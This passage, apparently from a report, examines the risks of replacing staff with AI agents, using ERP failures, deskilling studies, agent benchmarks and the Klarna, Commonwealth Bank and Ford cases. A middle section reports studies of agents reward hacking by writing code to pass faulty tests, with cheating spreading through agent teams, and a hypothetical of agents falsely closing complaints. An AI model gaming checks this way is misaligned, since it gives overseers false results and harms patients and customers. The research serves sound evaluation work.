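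Adding people did not quickly restore the service. Goss Gilroy Inc. heard that a newcomer can take several years to fully understand federal pay. The government also had not formally arranged for advisers to pass on what they knew before it eliminated their positions. New employees therefore had to learn a complicated job from colleagues who were struggling with a backlog and unfamiliar software. The 16 months after the launch included only two in which the centre processed more requests than it received. By June 2017, about 49,000 employees had been waiting more than a year for at least one request.

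At that point, uncorrected pay errors totaled more than C$520 million. The government owed C$228 million to 51,000 employees, and 59,000 employees owed it C$295 million. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, because overpaying one employee doesn't help another who was underpaid and can't pay the rent.

A Senate committee later estimated that the government would incur about C$2.2 billion in unplanned spending, more than 30 years' worth of the expected C$70 million annual savings. The total includes software repairs, so not all of it came from losing staff, but it gives some idea of how much more the government risked than it stood to save. The government now plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce.

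### How a firm forgets

In the Phoenix case, employees took knowledge with them when they left. Economists have also tried to measure how quickly an organization's experience loses its value. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000), a well-known example, examined the labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 airliner.

Manufacturers usually need fewer hours of labour for each successive aircraft because workers and managers learn from the earlier ones. But Lockheed needed more hours per aircraft after it sharply reduced production in the 1970s. Benkard found that a model in which experience fades over time explained Lockheed's data better than one in which it lasts forever.

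The aircraft data show forgetting across the whole factory but do not show what individual workers forgot. Some workers left, others changed jobs, and those who stayed may have become less practised. Lockheed also introduced a different version of the aircraft, which made some earlier experience less useful. A company that hands a function to agents may lose experience at a very different rate. But the study suggests that managers shouldn't assume a company will permanently keep the knowledge its employees have gained.

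### Losing a skill without losing the employee

People can also lose skills while staying in the same job. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied a Finnish accounting services company with almost 1,000 employees. For at least seven years, its accountants had used a program that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings.

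This work is complicated in Finland because a company can write off the cost of an asset at one rate in its accounts and another for tax, and then has to track the difference, sometimes for years. The program calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms. It was so reliable that the accountants rarely used its built-in explanations, and they paid little attention to training on new tax rules because the vendor would update the program.

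In 2015 the company replaced this program and its main accounting system with a single, more general system. The accountants then had to do much of the fixed-asset work by hand, and they struggled. One had forgotten how to do the calculations, and another had never learned because she started the work after the program was in place.

The accountants could not even tell the company what the new system needed. When the company was choosing its features, someone dismissed as a "luxury" the function that allocated differences between the two sets of write-offs. The old program had done this automatically, and the accountants had not realized it needed doing. They discovered the omission only when balance sheet figures failed to match, by which time two years of allocations were missing.

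The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses and working through problems together. They copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked new calculations against historical results. For the hardest cases, they paid the program's vendor for advice. They could do this because they were still there, they could still view the old records in the program, and an outside expert was available. A company that had dismissed its accountants and deleted the program would have found recovery much harder.

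The study provides evidence of how a skill can disappear, but little evidence of how often this happens. It covers one firm, and only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had worked with both systems. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the firm began using the program, so the researchers relied on what people remembered. The replacement system also did less than the old one, which would have created extra work even for accountants who had forgotten nothing.

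*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same company, draws on 25 interviews to explain why nobody had noticed the problem. As the accountants came to trust the program, they paid less attention to it, put less effort into maintaining their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. This gave them even more reason to rely on it. Good results hid the loss, because as long as the software keeps running, a team produces the same output whether or not it can still do the work.

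Earlier research on whether automation erodes skill is mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who relied on decision software lost knowledge, but also one in which employees using an ERP system did not. In another study, people knew less about the task but more about the software, which made up for the loss. The results may differ partly because of when researchers tested people, since a lost skill is hard to detect until someone needs it. The effect may also vary by job. People get some practice judging answers when software only recommends them, but may get none when it completes the whole task.

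### Doctors after three months with AI

A study of colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to examine the bowel, suggests that performance could decline much faster. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

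Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 6-point fall was statistically significant. The doctors were experienced, so a lack of basic training is an unlikely explanation.

The study does not prove that AI made the doctors worse, because it did not randomly assign them to work with or without exposure to AI. Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is also too short to tell whether performance would have kept falling, levelled off or recovered. The study also does not measure how well the doctors did with the AI switched on, which matters most to patients as long as the AI is available.

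If the effect is real, it complicates the plan of keeping the customer service firm's 100 employees for three months after a wholesale launch. Employees who spend those months on other work will still know the customers and the policies, but they may be slower or less accurate when they return to the phones. The firm could reduce this risk by giving each employee a few real requests every week, which would also let it keep comparing the agents' work with the employees'.

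### What an organization can record beforehand

Institutional knowledge includes written procedures, unwritten judgement and knowing whom to ask. Organizations can record some of it before people leave, but written procedures are much easier to preserve than the other two.

Developers had to put more than 80,000 written rules into Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system. According to Goss Gilroy Inc., some project executives dismissed concerns by saying that they were just "replacing a giant calculator". But pay depended on more than applying the rules to complete and timely information.

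In practice the information often came late. Phoenix expected departments to enter changes as they happened, but they were used to sending many of them afterwards. Paperwork for new employees, for instance, typically arrived eight to ten days after they started work. Advisers dealt with such cases all the time, so they could have warned the designers that late information was normal. The Auditor General of Canada found that the pay department did not draw on departments' extensive experience with complex pay requests. It also did not give departments a full list of Phoenix's functions to check.

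An organization can find gaps in its written procedures by asking someone unfamiliar with the job to follow them. This is worth doing while the people who wrote them are still available to explain what they left out. A procedure that only experts can follow is of little use to a new employee, and an AI agent may fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

Judgement is harder to record because people often can't explain how they do something they do well. The Finnish accountants similarly didn't know what their software did for them. Employees asked to write down everything they know will therefore probably leave out important things. A better approach is to give them difficult cases from the past, ask what they would do and why, and keep the answers. The customer service firm could collect answers about 200 disputed refunds. New employees could learn from them, and the firm could use them to test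 its agents. But the collection would cover only the kinds of dispute someone thought to include, and it would become outdated as products and policies changed.

Knowing whom to ask also depends on other people staying. Employees in the 46 departments used to have a pay adviser in their own organization. After centralization, many departments set up offices to help employees follow up on pay problems, which partly replaced that contact. The pay department also began assigning teams of specialists at the centre to particular departments. Lemay told the parliamentary committee that these teams had reduced the backlog by 30% in a trial with three departments. The pay department was also hiring at the time, so the teams may not account for the whole reduction, but the trial gives some support to the idea that advisers work better when they know the organization they serve.

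A firm can write down that Maria in the warehouse knows how to trace a missing parcel, but the note is useful only while she works there. If the firm automates the warehouse and customer service in the same month, she may be gone before anyone reads it. Staggering departures across departments preserves more of this knowledge than a longer list of contacts would.

### Knowledge that has become obsolete

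Some knowledge is not worth keeping. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out, few people need to change gears by hand once their cars do it automatically, and maintaining an old skill takes time that could go to learning a new one. A successful replacement for a 40-year-old pay program would have made a pay adviser's knowledge of its quirks useless. If organizations refused to let any skill fade, they would lose much of the benefit of automation.

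This is a good reply to anyone who thinks losing a skill is always harmful. It is a weaker reason to dismiss experienced staff at launch, because nobody can be sure which skills are obsolete until the new arrangement has worked for some time. If the organization has to go back to the old program, it will again need people who know its quirks. It needs people who know the pay rules either way, since someone has to recognize when the new system has applied them wrongly.

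The Finnish company shows how a skill can seem obsolete for years and then become necessary. Management replaced the fixed-asset program to simplify the company's computer systems, even though the program had never failed. A company that relies on an AI agent could face the same problem if the vendor withdrew a model or raised its price.

The extra manual work frustrated the company's accounting manager, who thought automation was the only way forward in a business with thin profit margins. But he was also glad that his team again understood the calculations well enough to notice when a number looked wrong. The accountants could be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepared, even if they didn't understand how the software had produced them.

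## Tests of AI agents, and how far the ERP comparison holds

Failed ERP launches are a reason for caution about AI agents only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. The argument from one to the other has four premises: that nobody can be sure before a launch that the new system will do the work, that a small live trial will show much of what would go wrong at full scale, that reversing a full launch is very expensive, and that moving in stages does not cost more than it saves. If all four hold, an organization should start small and expand as evidence comes in.

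The launches at Queensland Health, TSB and the Canadian government are good evidence that reversing a launch is expensive. Tests of agents provide evidence on the other premises, and they are better controlled than anything in the ERP record because researchers can run the same task dozens of times and change one thing.

### Whether agents can do whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete commissioned projects, mostly from freelancers who sold samples of their past work. The projects include architecture, product design, data analysis and video games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

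An agent receives the client's brief and files, then produces the finished work. Three people compare this work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Many failures were obvious, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a rate of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Its predecessor,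 Fable 5.1, had a rate of 17.9%.

Better models account for only part of the rise in the score between October and the summer. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would. The score therefore reflects both the model and this setup, and a firm that buys the model without the reviewer may get worse results.

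Even a perfect score would not show that agents can run a business function. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, so it omits most of customer service.

The ORGWorld test comes closer to an ordinary job. It puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organization's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day's result were independent of the others, an agent with Fable 5.2's completion rate would complete all five days of a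 workweek about 16% of the time.

The premise that nobody can be sure beforehand therefore holds for agents too, but for a different reason. ERP packages already worked at other companies, so a buyer mostly had to worry about whether the software would fit its own. It is still uncertain which parts of a job agents can do at all.

Managers also can't tell which jobs agents can do from how hard those jobs are for people. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate on the index did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A firm that plans to start with requests people find easy and move on to harder ones may have them in the wrong order, so it needs to try a few of every type early on.

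### What a fast-rising score means for a plan

A score that rises this fast is a reason to wait. A firm that rebuilt its procedures around Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 did so a few months before a model appeared that could complete 2.6 times as many of the projects. As in Tewari's model, the firm loses little if it can easily swap one AI model for another.

The same score is also a reason not to fix a slow schedule in advance. Suppose the customer service firm had decided in October 2025 to move one of its ten types of request to agents every four months. It would finish in early 2029, still following a schedule based on agents that could do 2.5% of freelance projects. Within about a year, the best score was 16 times higher. If agents had improved as much at the firm's own work, the firm would by then have been paying people to handle several types of request that agents could do well, only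 because those types were scheduled for later.

The results of a failed pilot go out of date in the same way. If Fable 5 did badly on billing disputes in July, that is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 will handle them in November. Managers who treat the July result as settled may not give their agents work they could now do.

A firm can move quickly and still wait for evidence if it bases each step on results instead of set dates. But more capable models do not shorten every step. In the earlier refund example, mistakes take about five weeks to come to light however capable the agent is, so the shortest useful interval between steps is about five weeks, even if a better model comes out in the third week.

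Managers who want to go faster will be tempted to have software judge the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and adjusted it until its verdicts matched those of human evaluators on four earlier models, which together had passed 3.3% of projects. The center then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Pass rate, human evaluators | Pass rate, automated judge |
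|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If a firm had required a 15% pass rate before extending its use of agents, both models would have met it by the judge's ratings, but neither would have by human evaluators' ratings. The judge ranked models in roughly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between two agents, but it was a poor guide to whether either was good enough. Using a judge like this one would make failing systems more likely to pass a pilot just when new models arrive.

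### What a pilot with one agent would miss

TSB's pilot with about 1,600 employees could not show how its system would perform with millions of customers. AI agents present a similar problem of scale, because several agents working together can behave very differently from one agent doing the same work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so that no correct program could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

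Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a file that listed each agent's code from the previous round and labelled code that had passed the tests "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the difference came from wording. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A pilot with one agent would have revealed this part of the problem if it had used exactly the same instructions as the full launch. It could not have revealed the copying, because a lone agent has no other agents to copy.

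Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% after one round to 30% three rounds later, so a trial that ended after the first round would have missed the increase.

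The customer service firm could have a similar problem if it scores agents on how many cases they close. One agent might discover that marking a complaint "waiting for customer" removes it from the list of open cases. If the agents consult one another's closed cases when handling new ones, they might all be doing this within a week, and the firm's figures would improve.

A group of agents can also do worse without any agent breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so on the test records even a program that caught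 95% of cases and treated nobody unnecessarily would have cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

In one version a single agent did all the work, and in the other a manager agent split it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

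Transcripts of the runs suggest three reasons for the gap. Teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to attempt a repair when they did notice. These behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Each agent mostly kept to its own part of the job, as managers usually want.

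In this task, the programs that missed the most patients also tended to be the cheapest, so a hospital that judged the launch by its savings would have mistaken a failed launch for a successful one.

Groups of agents also have trouble when each one acts for a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a fully booked clinic that urgent patients call during the morning. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who lost it. In one setup, a single agent handled every call. In the other, each caller had a separate agent, which meant 17 to 52 agents. In another test, agents acting for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table compares one agent with a group on these tasks and on Vaid's.

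| Measure | One agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated on a programming problem (Vaid) | 7% | 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat |
| Urgent patients handled successfully, GPT-5.6-sol (Paliskara and colleagues) | 93% | 57% |
| Urgent patients handled successfully, Opus 5 (Paliskara and colleagues) | 85% | 70% |
| Share of the best possible result from the computing budget, Opus 5 (Paliskara and colleagues) | 64% | 30% |

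The clinic figures are for patients whose details arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients that the Opus 5 group failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was often not the cause of failure. In the computing test, many agents did nothing. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16.

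### How to make a pilot more informative

These experiments weaken, but do not refute, the premise that a small trial shows what would happen at full scale. Most of the problems appeared in groups of 4 to 16 agents, which are small enough to test easily in a pilot. The pilot needs several agents arranged as they will be after the full launch, with the same instructions, shared records and division of work. The number of agents should then also grow in steps. Participation was still falling as groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, so a good result with 4 would be weak evidence of how 50 would perform.

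Managers cannot predict how a group of agents will behave from the quality of the model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task, but the smallest on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Its gap on that task was 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

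The problems were often easy to fix once researchers had found the cause. Three added instructions raised the Opus 5 group's success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% for one agent handling every call. One instruction was to make the booking before ending the call. On the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program.

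Some obvious remedies worked poorly. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, agents placed a shared food order or booking for a group, and often finalized it before reading a message about what one person wanted. Letting only a designated lead check out did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. The firm would probably have to try several remedies on its own work, which is easier while people still do most of it.

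All three experiments used invented tasks, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so the sizes of the gaps may differ in a real department. The experiments still make it likely that pilots miss more problems with agents than a manager would guess. In the ten-type model, a pilot still beats a wholesale launch if it catches at least about a third of failing systems.

### Experiments inside companies

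Simulations cannot show how real employees and customers respond. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the workers decided what to send. With it, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and their quality fell slightly.

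The assistant was trained on the company's past conversations, and it appears to have passed on the habits of the best workers to newer workers. A firm that used such a system to replace its best workers would lose the source of those habits, which would be a problem whenever products or policies change.

The gradual rollout is also what allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to measure the effect. Suppose the customer service firm has a northern and a southern region, each with 80 complaints per 10,000 calls in February. It gives the northern calls to agents in March and leaves the southern ones with staff until June. In May, the north has 90 complaints per 10,000 calls and the south has 110, because the firm has sold a faulty batch of products. Looking only at the north, managers would conclude that the agents had added 10 complaints. But complaints in the south rose by 30 over the same months,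 so the better estimate of the agents' effect is

(90 − 80) − (110 − 80) = −20

The agents seem to have prevented about 20 complaints per 10,000 calls. If the firm had switched both regions in March, it would have seen only the rise in complaints and might have abandoned agents that were working. Queensland Health had the same difficulty after changing everything on one date.

The method depends on the two regions being alike in other respects. If managers begin with the region that has better supervisors, the agents will get credit for the supervisors' work, so it is better to choose the order at random. The comparison is also most reliable before the south switches. After that, the north is a poor baseline because its agents and supervisors may still be improving. The two months between the waves of Canada's Phoenix launch left little time for such a comparison.

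In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, so a trial can also correct managers who are too pessimistic.

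In both companies, people still made the decisions. Support workers chose which replies to send, and recruiters read the results of every interview and decided whom to hire. The experiments are therefore good evidence for giving agents part of a job, but only weak evidence about closing a department.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to replacing staff. It gave agents its employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round with six models and found that none met the standard for an employee. Agents that score 65% can save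 staff a lot of time if the staff finish the work themselves, but if they have already left, nobody is there to finish it.

### Where agents differ from ERP systems

Agents are cheaper to deploy in stages than ERP was. A company that installs ERP modules one at a time needs temporary links to its old systems, but an agent can often use the same records and tools as the employees who still do the rest of the work. The firm can send it one type of request, or every tenth request regardless of type, which would be almost impossible with a general ledger. This lowers *C*, the cost of running a mixed arrangement, in the inequality for choosing between a pilot and a wholesale launch, and so favours the pilot.

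Agents also need less data migration than ERP systems. TSB could not go back partly because it had moved its customers' accounts, whereas a firm that gives its phone lines to agents can leave its customer records where they are. Records of what the agents promised still matter, but the main difficulty in going back is having lost staff. Canada's payroll is therefore a closer precedent than TSB's migration.

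Agents are also harder to stage safely because they are more likely to produce faulty work that looks finished. Faults in conventional software are often obvious, as when TSB's customers could not log in or an error halted Queensland Health's third pay run. By contrast, when a Remote Labor Index project called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would not have known that the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail.

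This difference may grow as agents improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the model still falls well behind people in places, but that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. If errors become rarer and less obvious, a firm will need more cases and more time to find them, so each stage may have to last longer.

Copies of an agent are also more likely than employees to share a fault. If an agent misreads the refund policy, every copy will probably do the same, whereas if one clerk in 100 misreads it, only one customer in 100 is affected. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents choosing between services. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. In two of the models,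 agents chose each service about equally often overall in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity. Agents with identical inputs tend to make the same choice, so they crowd one service and leave another idle.

Shared faults make it more dangerous to launch all the agents at once, because there is no mix of good and bad judgement to average out. They also make a pilot more informative. A fault found in five copies of an agent is very likely to be in every copy, whereas a trial of five clerks reveals little about the other 95. Correcting the fault once can also correct it in every copy.

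Using agents from two suppliers may give only limited protection against a shared fault. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two different developers failed the same task, they had at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but a firm planning to use one agent to check another should still test whether they make the same mistakes.

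Finally, the supplier can change an agent after the firm has tested it. A company that runs its own ERP system can usually decide when to install a new version, but a firm that rents a model has less control. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch and later restored it. Anthropic also routes many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, so an insurer that uses Fable 5.2 for medical claims might get some answers from a model it never tested.

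A newer model can also behave worse in a particular arrangement. On the sepsis task, replacing Opus 4.7 with the more capable Mythos Preview would have widened the gap between the team and the single agent from 36 points to 59. Changing the model is therefore a small cutover, and it affects every copy at once unless the firm phases it in. But a model change is much easier to test than an ERP cutover. The customer service firm could run each new version on the same 200 disputed refunds from past years before any customer speaks to it.

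## Companies that gave work to agents, and those that reversed

Since 2024, several companies have given work to AI, cut staff or stopped hiring, and later brought people back. In the best-documented cases, the company had moved only part of a function to AI, and some of the reported reversals were much smaller than they appeared from the headlines. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than critics often claim that replacing employees with AI fails.

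### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a customer service assistant in early 2024 using OpenAI's technology. According to Klarna's figures for the first month, published by OpenAI, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of all customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna estimated that the assistant would add $40 million to profit that year.

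It is unclear how many jobs the figure of 700 represents. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wrote that an average of 3,000 people at outsourcing firms had handled its customer service. The plainest reading is that the assistant did the work of 700 of those 3,000 people, or 23%, while taking two thirds of the chats, perhaps because it took the short, simple ones. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024) suggests instead that 700 is the number of people on duty at any moment. Covering three shifts a day would then take 2,100 people, or 70% of the workforce.

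The newsletter's writer also tested Klarna's assistant for 15 minutes. It never made anything up, but it passed anything complicated to a person. Klarna had therefore moved the simple questions to AI and kept people for the rest.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg News that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview, reports that Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. By then it had recruited two, who worked remotely and logged in when they chose, as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped such workers would eventually replace the "few thousand" outsourced workers it still used.

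A Klarna spokesperson told Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelancers. A week later Siemiatkowski denied that the company had retreated. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was now doing the work of about 800 people and answering harder questions. For example, it could explain to customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service, which it could not do at launch.

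So Klarna never rolled back its assistant. It decided to spend more on the people who handle what the assistant can't.

It is less clear how Klarna noticed the lower quality, because its published measures had not fallen. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, but the two were answering different questions. If the assistant gets the easy questions and people get the disputes, equal scores could mean the assistant is doing worse than people would have done on the same easy questions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not deal with more complicated problems.

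Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off service workers with institutional knowledge. According to Siemiatkowski, whose account Customer Experience Dive reported in February 2026, nobody lost a job, because the outsourcing firms moved their employees to other clients. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a worker who moves to another client still has a job but Klarna no longer has someone who knows its products. Outsourcing does make it easier to bring people back, because a large supplier can send more workers at short notice, though they would have to learn the work again.

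By late 2025 Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees. The company's own workforce, which is separate from the outsourced one, had also shrunk by 49% since the end of 2022, according to Klarna (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects it to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. Demand is still growing, and Klarna (2026) counted 122 million active customers in the third quarter, 8 million more than a year earlier.

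Klarna has been more careful with its newest product, an assistant that helps customers shop, make bookings and return goods. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a first group of users got access in November.

### What Klarna's accounts show

Klarna's financial reports include a line for "customer service and operations", which can be used to partly check its claims about savings. The annual figures come from its stock market prospectus, as Fintech Takes reports them, and the quarterly figures come from Klarna (2025) and Klarna (2026).

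| Period | Customer service and operations | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% |
| 2024 | $203 million | −15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | +20% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | +14% |

Costs fell as fast in the year before the assistant launched as in the year after, so something else was already reducing them. Klarna's claim that service costs per transaction fell by 40%, from $0.32 to $0.19, also doesn't isolate the assistant's effect. The comparison runs from early 2023 to early 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive, and the assistant was in use for only about half of that time.

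The later rise in costs doesn't show that the assistant failed either. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that it had saved $60 million, meaning compared with what Klarna would otherwise have spent as it grew. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, service and operations costs rose by 14%, the number of active customers by 8% and the value of purchases by 18%, so Klarna was spending about 5% more per customer and about 4% less per dollar of purchases. These costs also include operations other than customer service. The assistant may have saved a useful amount, but outsiders cannot confirm $60 million from these figures.

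### Commonwealth Bank's 45 roles

Commonwealth Bank of Australia attempted a far smaller cut than Klarna's and had to cancel it within a month. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would eliminate 45 customer service roles because a new voice bot had reduced the calls reaching its staff by about 2,000 a week. The fullest account is in Chinese, in Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026; roughly, "More than half of the bosses who got carried away with AI layoffs regret it").

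The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The dispute showed that calls were rising. The bank had been offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, as *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) also describes. The bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong and let the affected employees keep their jobs or leave with a payment.

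The bank may have mistaken the number of calls its bot answered for a drop in its staff's workload. Suppose the bot answers 2,000 calls a week, but a confusing new fee leads customers to make 3,000 more calls a week than before. Staff then have 1,000 extra calls to take, even though the bot's figures look excellent.

The size of the cut is also hard to explain from the bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week. That is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 full-time employees, so the reduction would have made them all redundant only if each call took most of an hour.

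The bank could reverse course easily because it had barely started. The employees were still available and still knew the job, so the bank mainly had to withdraw its decision. One of them, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked there for 25 years and had spent the last few years working on the bank's customer service bot. When the bot could not answer a question, she and her colleagues took over, wrote the correct answer and used it to improve the bot. If the cut had gone ahead, the bank would have lost some of the people who were correcting its bot.

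Overtime and team leaders answering calls were visible signs that the staff had too much work, but the bank reconsidered the cut only after the union challenged it. A company without a strong union, or in a country where employers can dismiss people the same day, might have discovered the mistake after the staff had left. The month was also hard on the staff, and the union said some of them worried about paying their bills.

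### Ford's quality engineers

Ford's case is about automated quality tools more than agents. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). Ford rehired fewer than the 350 people some accounts report, because the total includes promotions and, as Illingworth writes, only some of the engineers were former employees.

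Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements "would produce a high-quality product". Design requirements contain only the knowledge a carmaker has written down. Experienced engineers also know which parts tend to fail even when they meet the specification, and Ford had apparently assumed it could do without much of that knowledge.

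Illingworth suggests that the cost of warranty repairs revealed the missing expertise. If so, the problem took time to appear, because a car has to be built, sold and driven before it breaks down. A customer service firm might learn of a wrongly refused refund within weeks, but a carmaker that removes its inspectors could build many thousands of cars before the first repairs show a pattern.

Ford's results have since improved. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that lower warranty and recall costs were helping by "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". In the same week that Poon spoke, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality for the first time in 16 years. Illingworth gives the engineers too much credit by treating the savings as the measure of their worth, since Ford kept using its AI tools and told Bussewitz that the tools, combined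 with the engineers' expertise, were an important part of the gains.

Ford therefore corrected its arrangement by adding people, and Klarna did much the same. Both ended up with partial automation, as *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* would predict.

### Companies that automated heavily and did not go back

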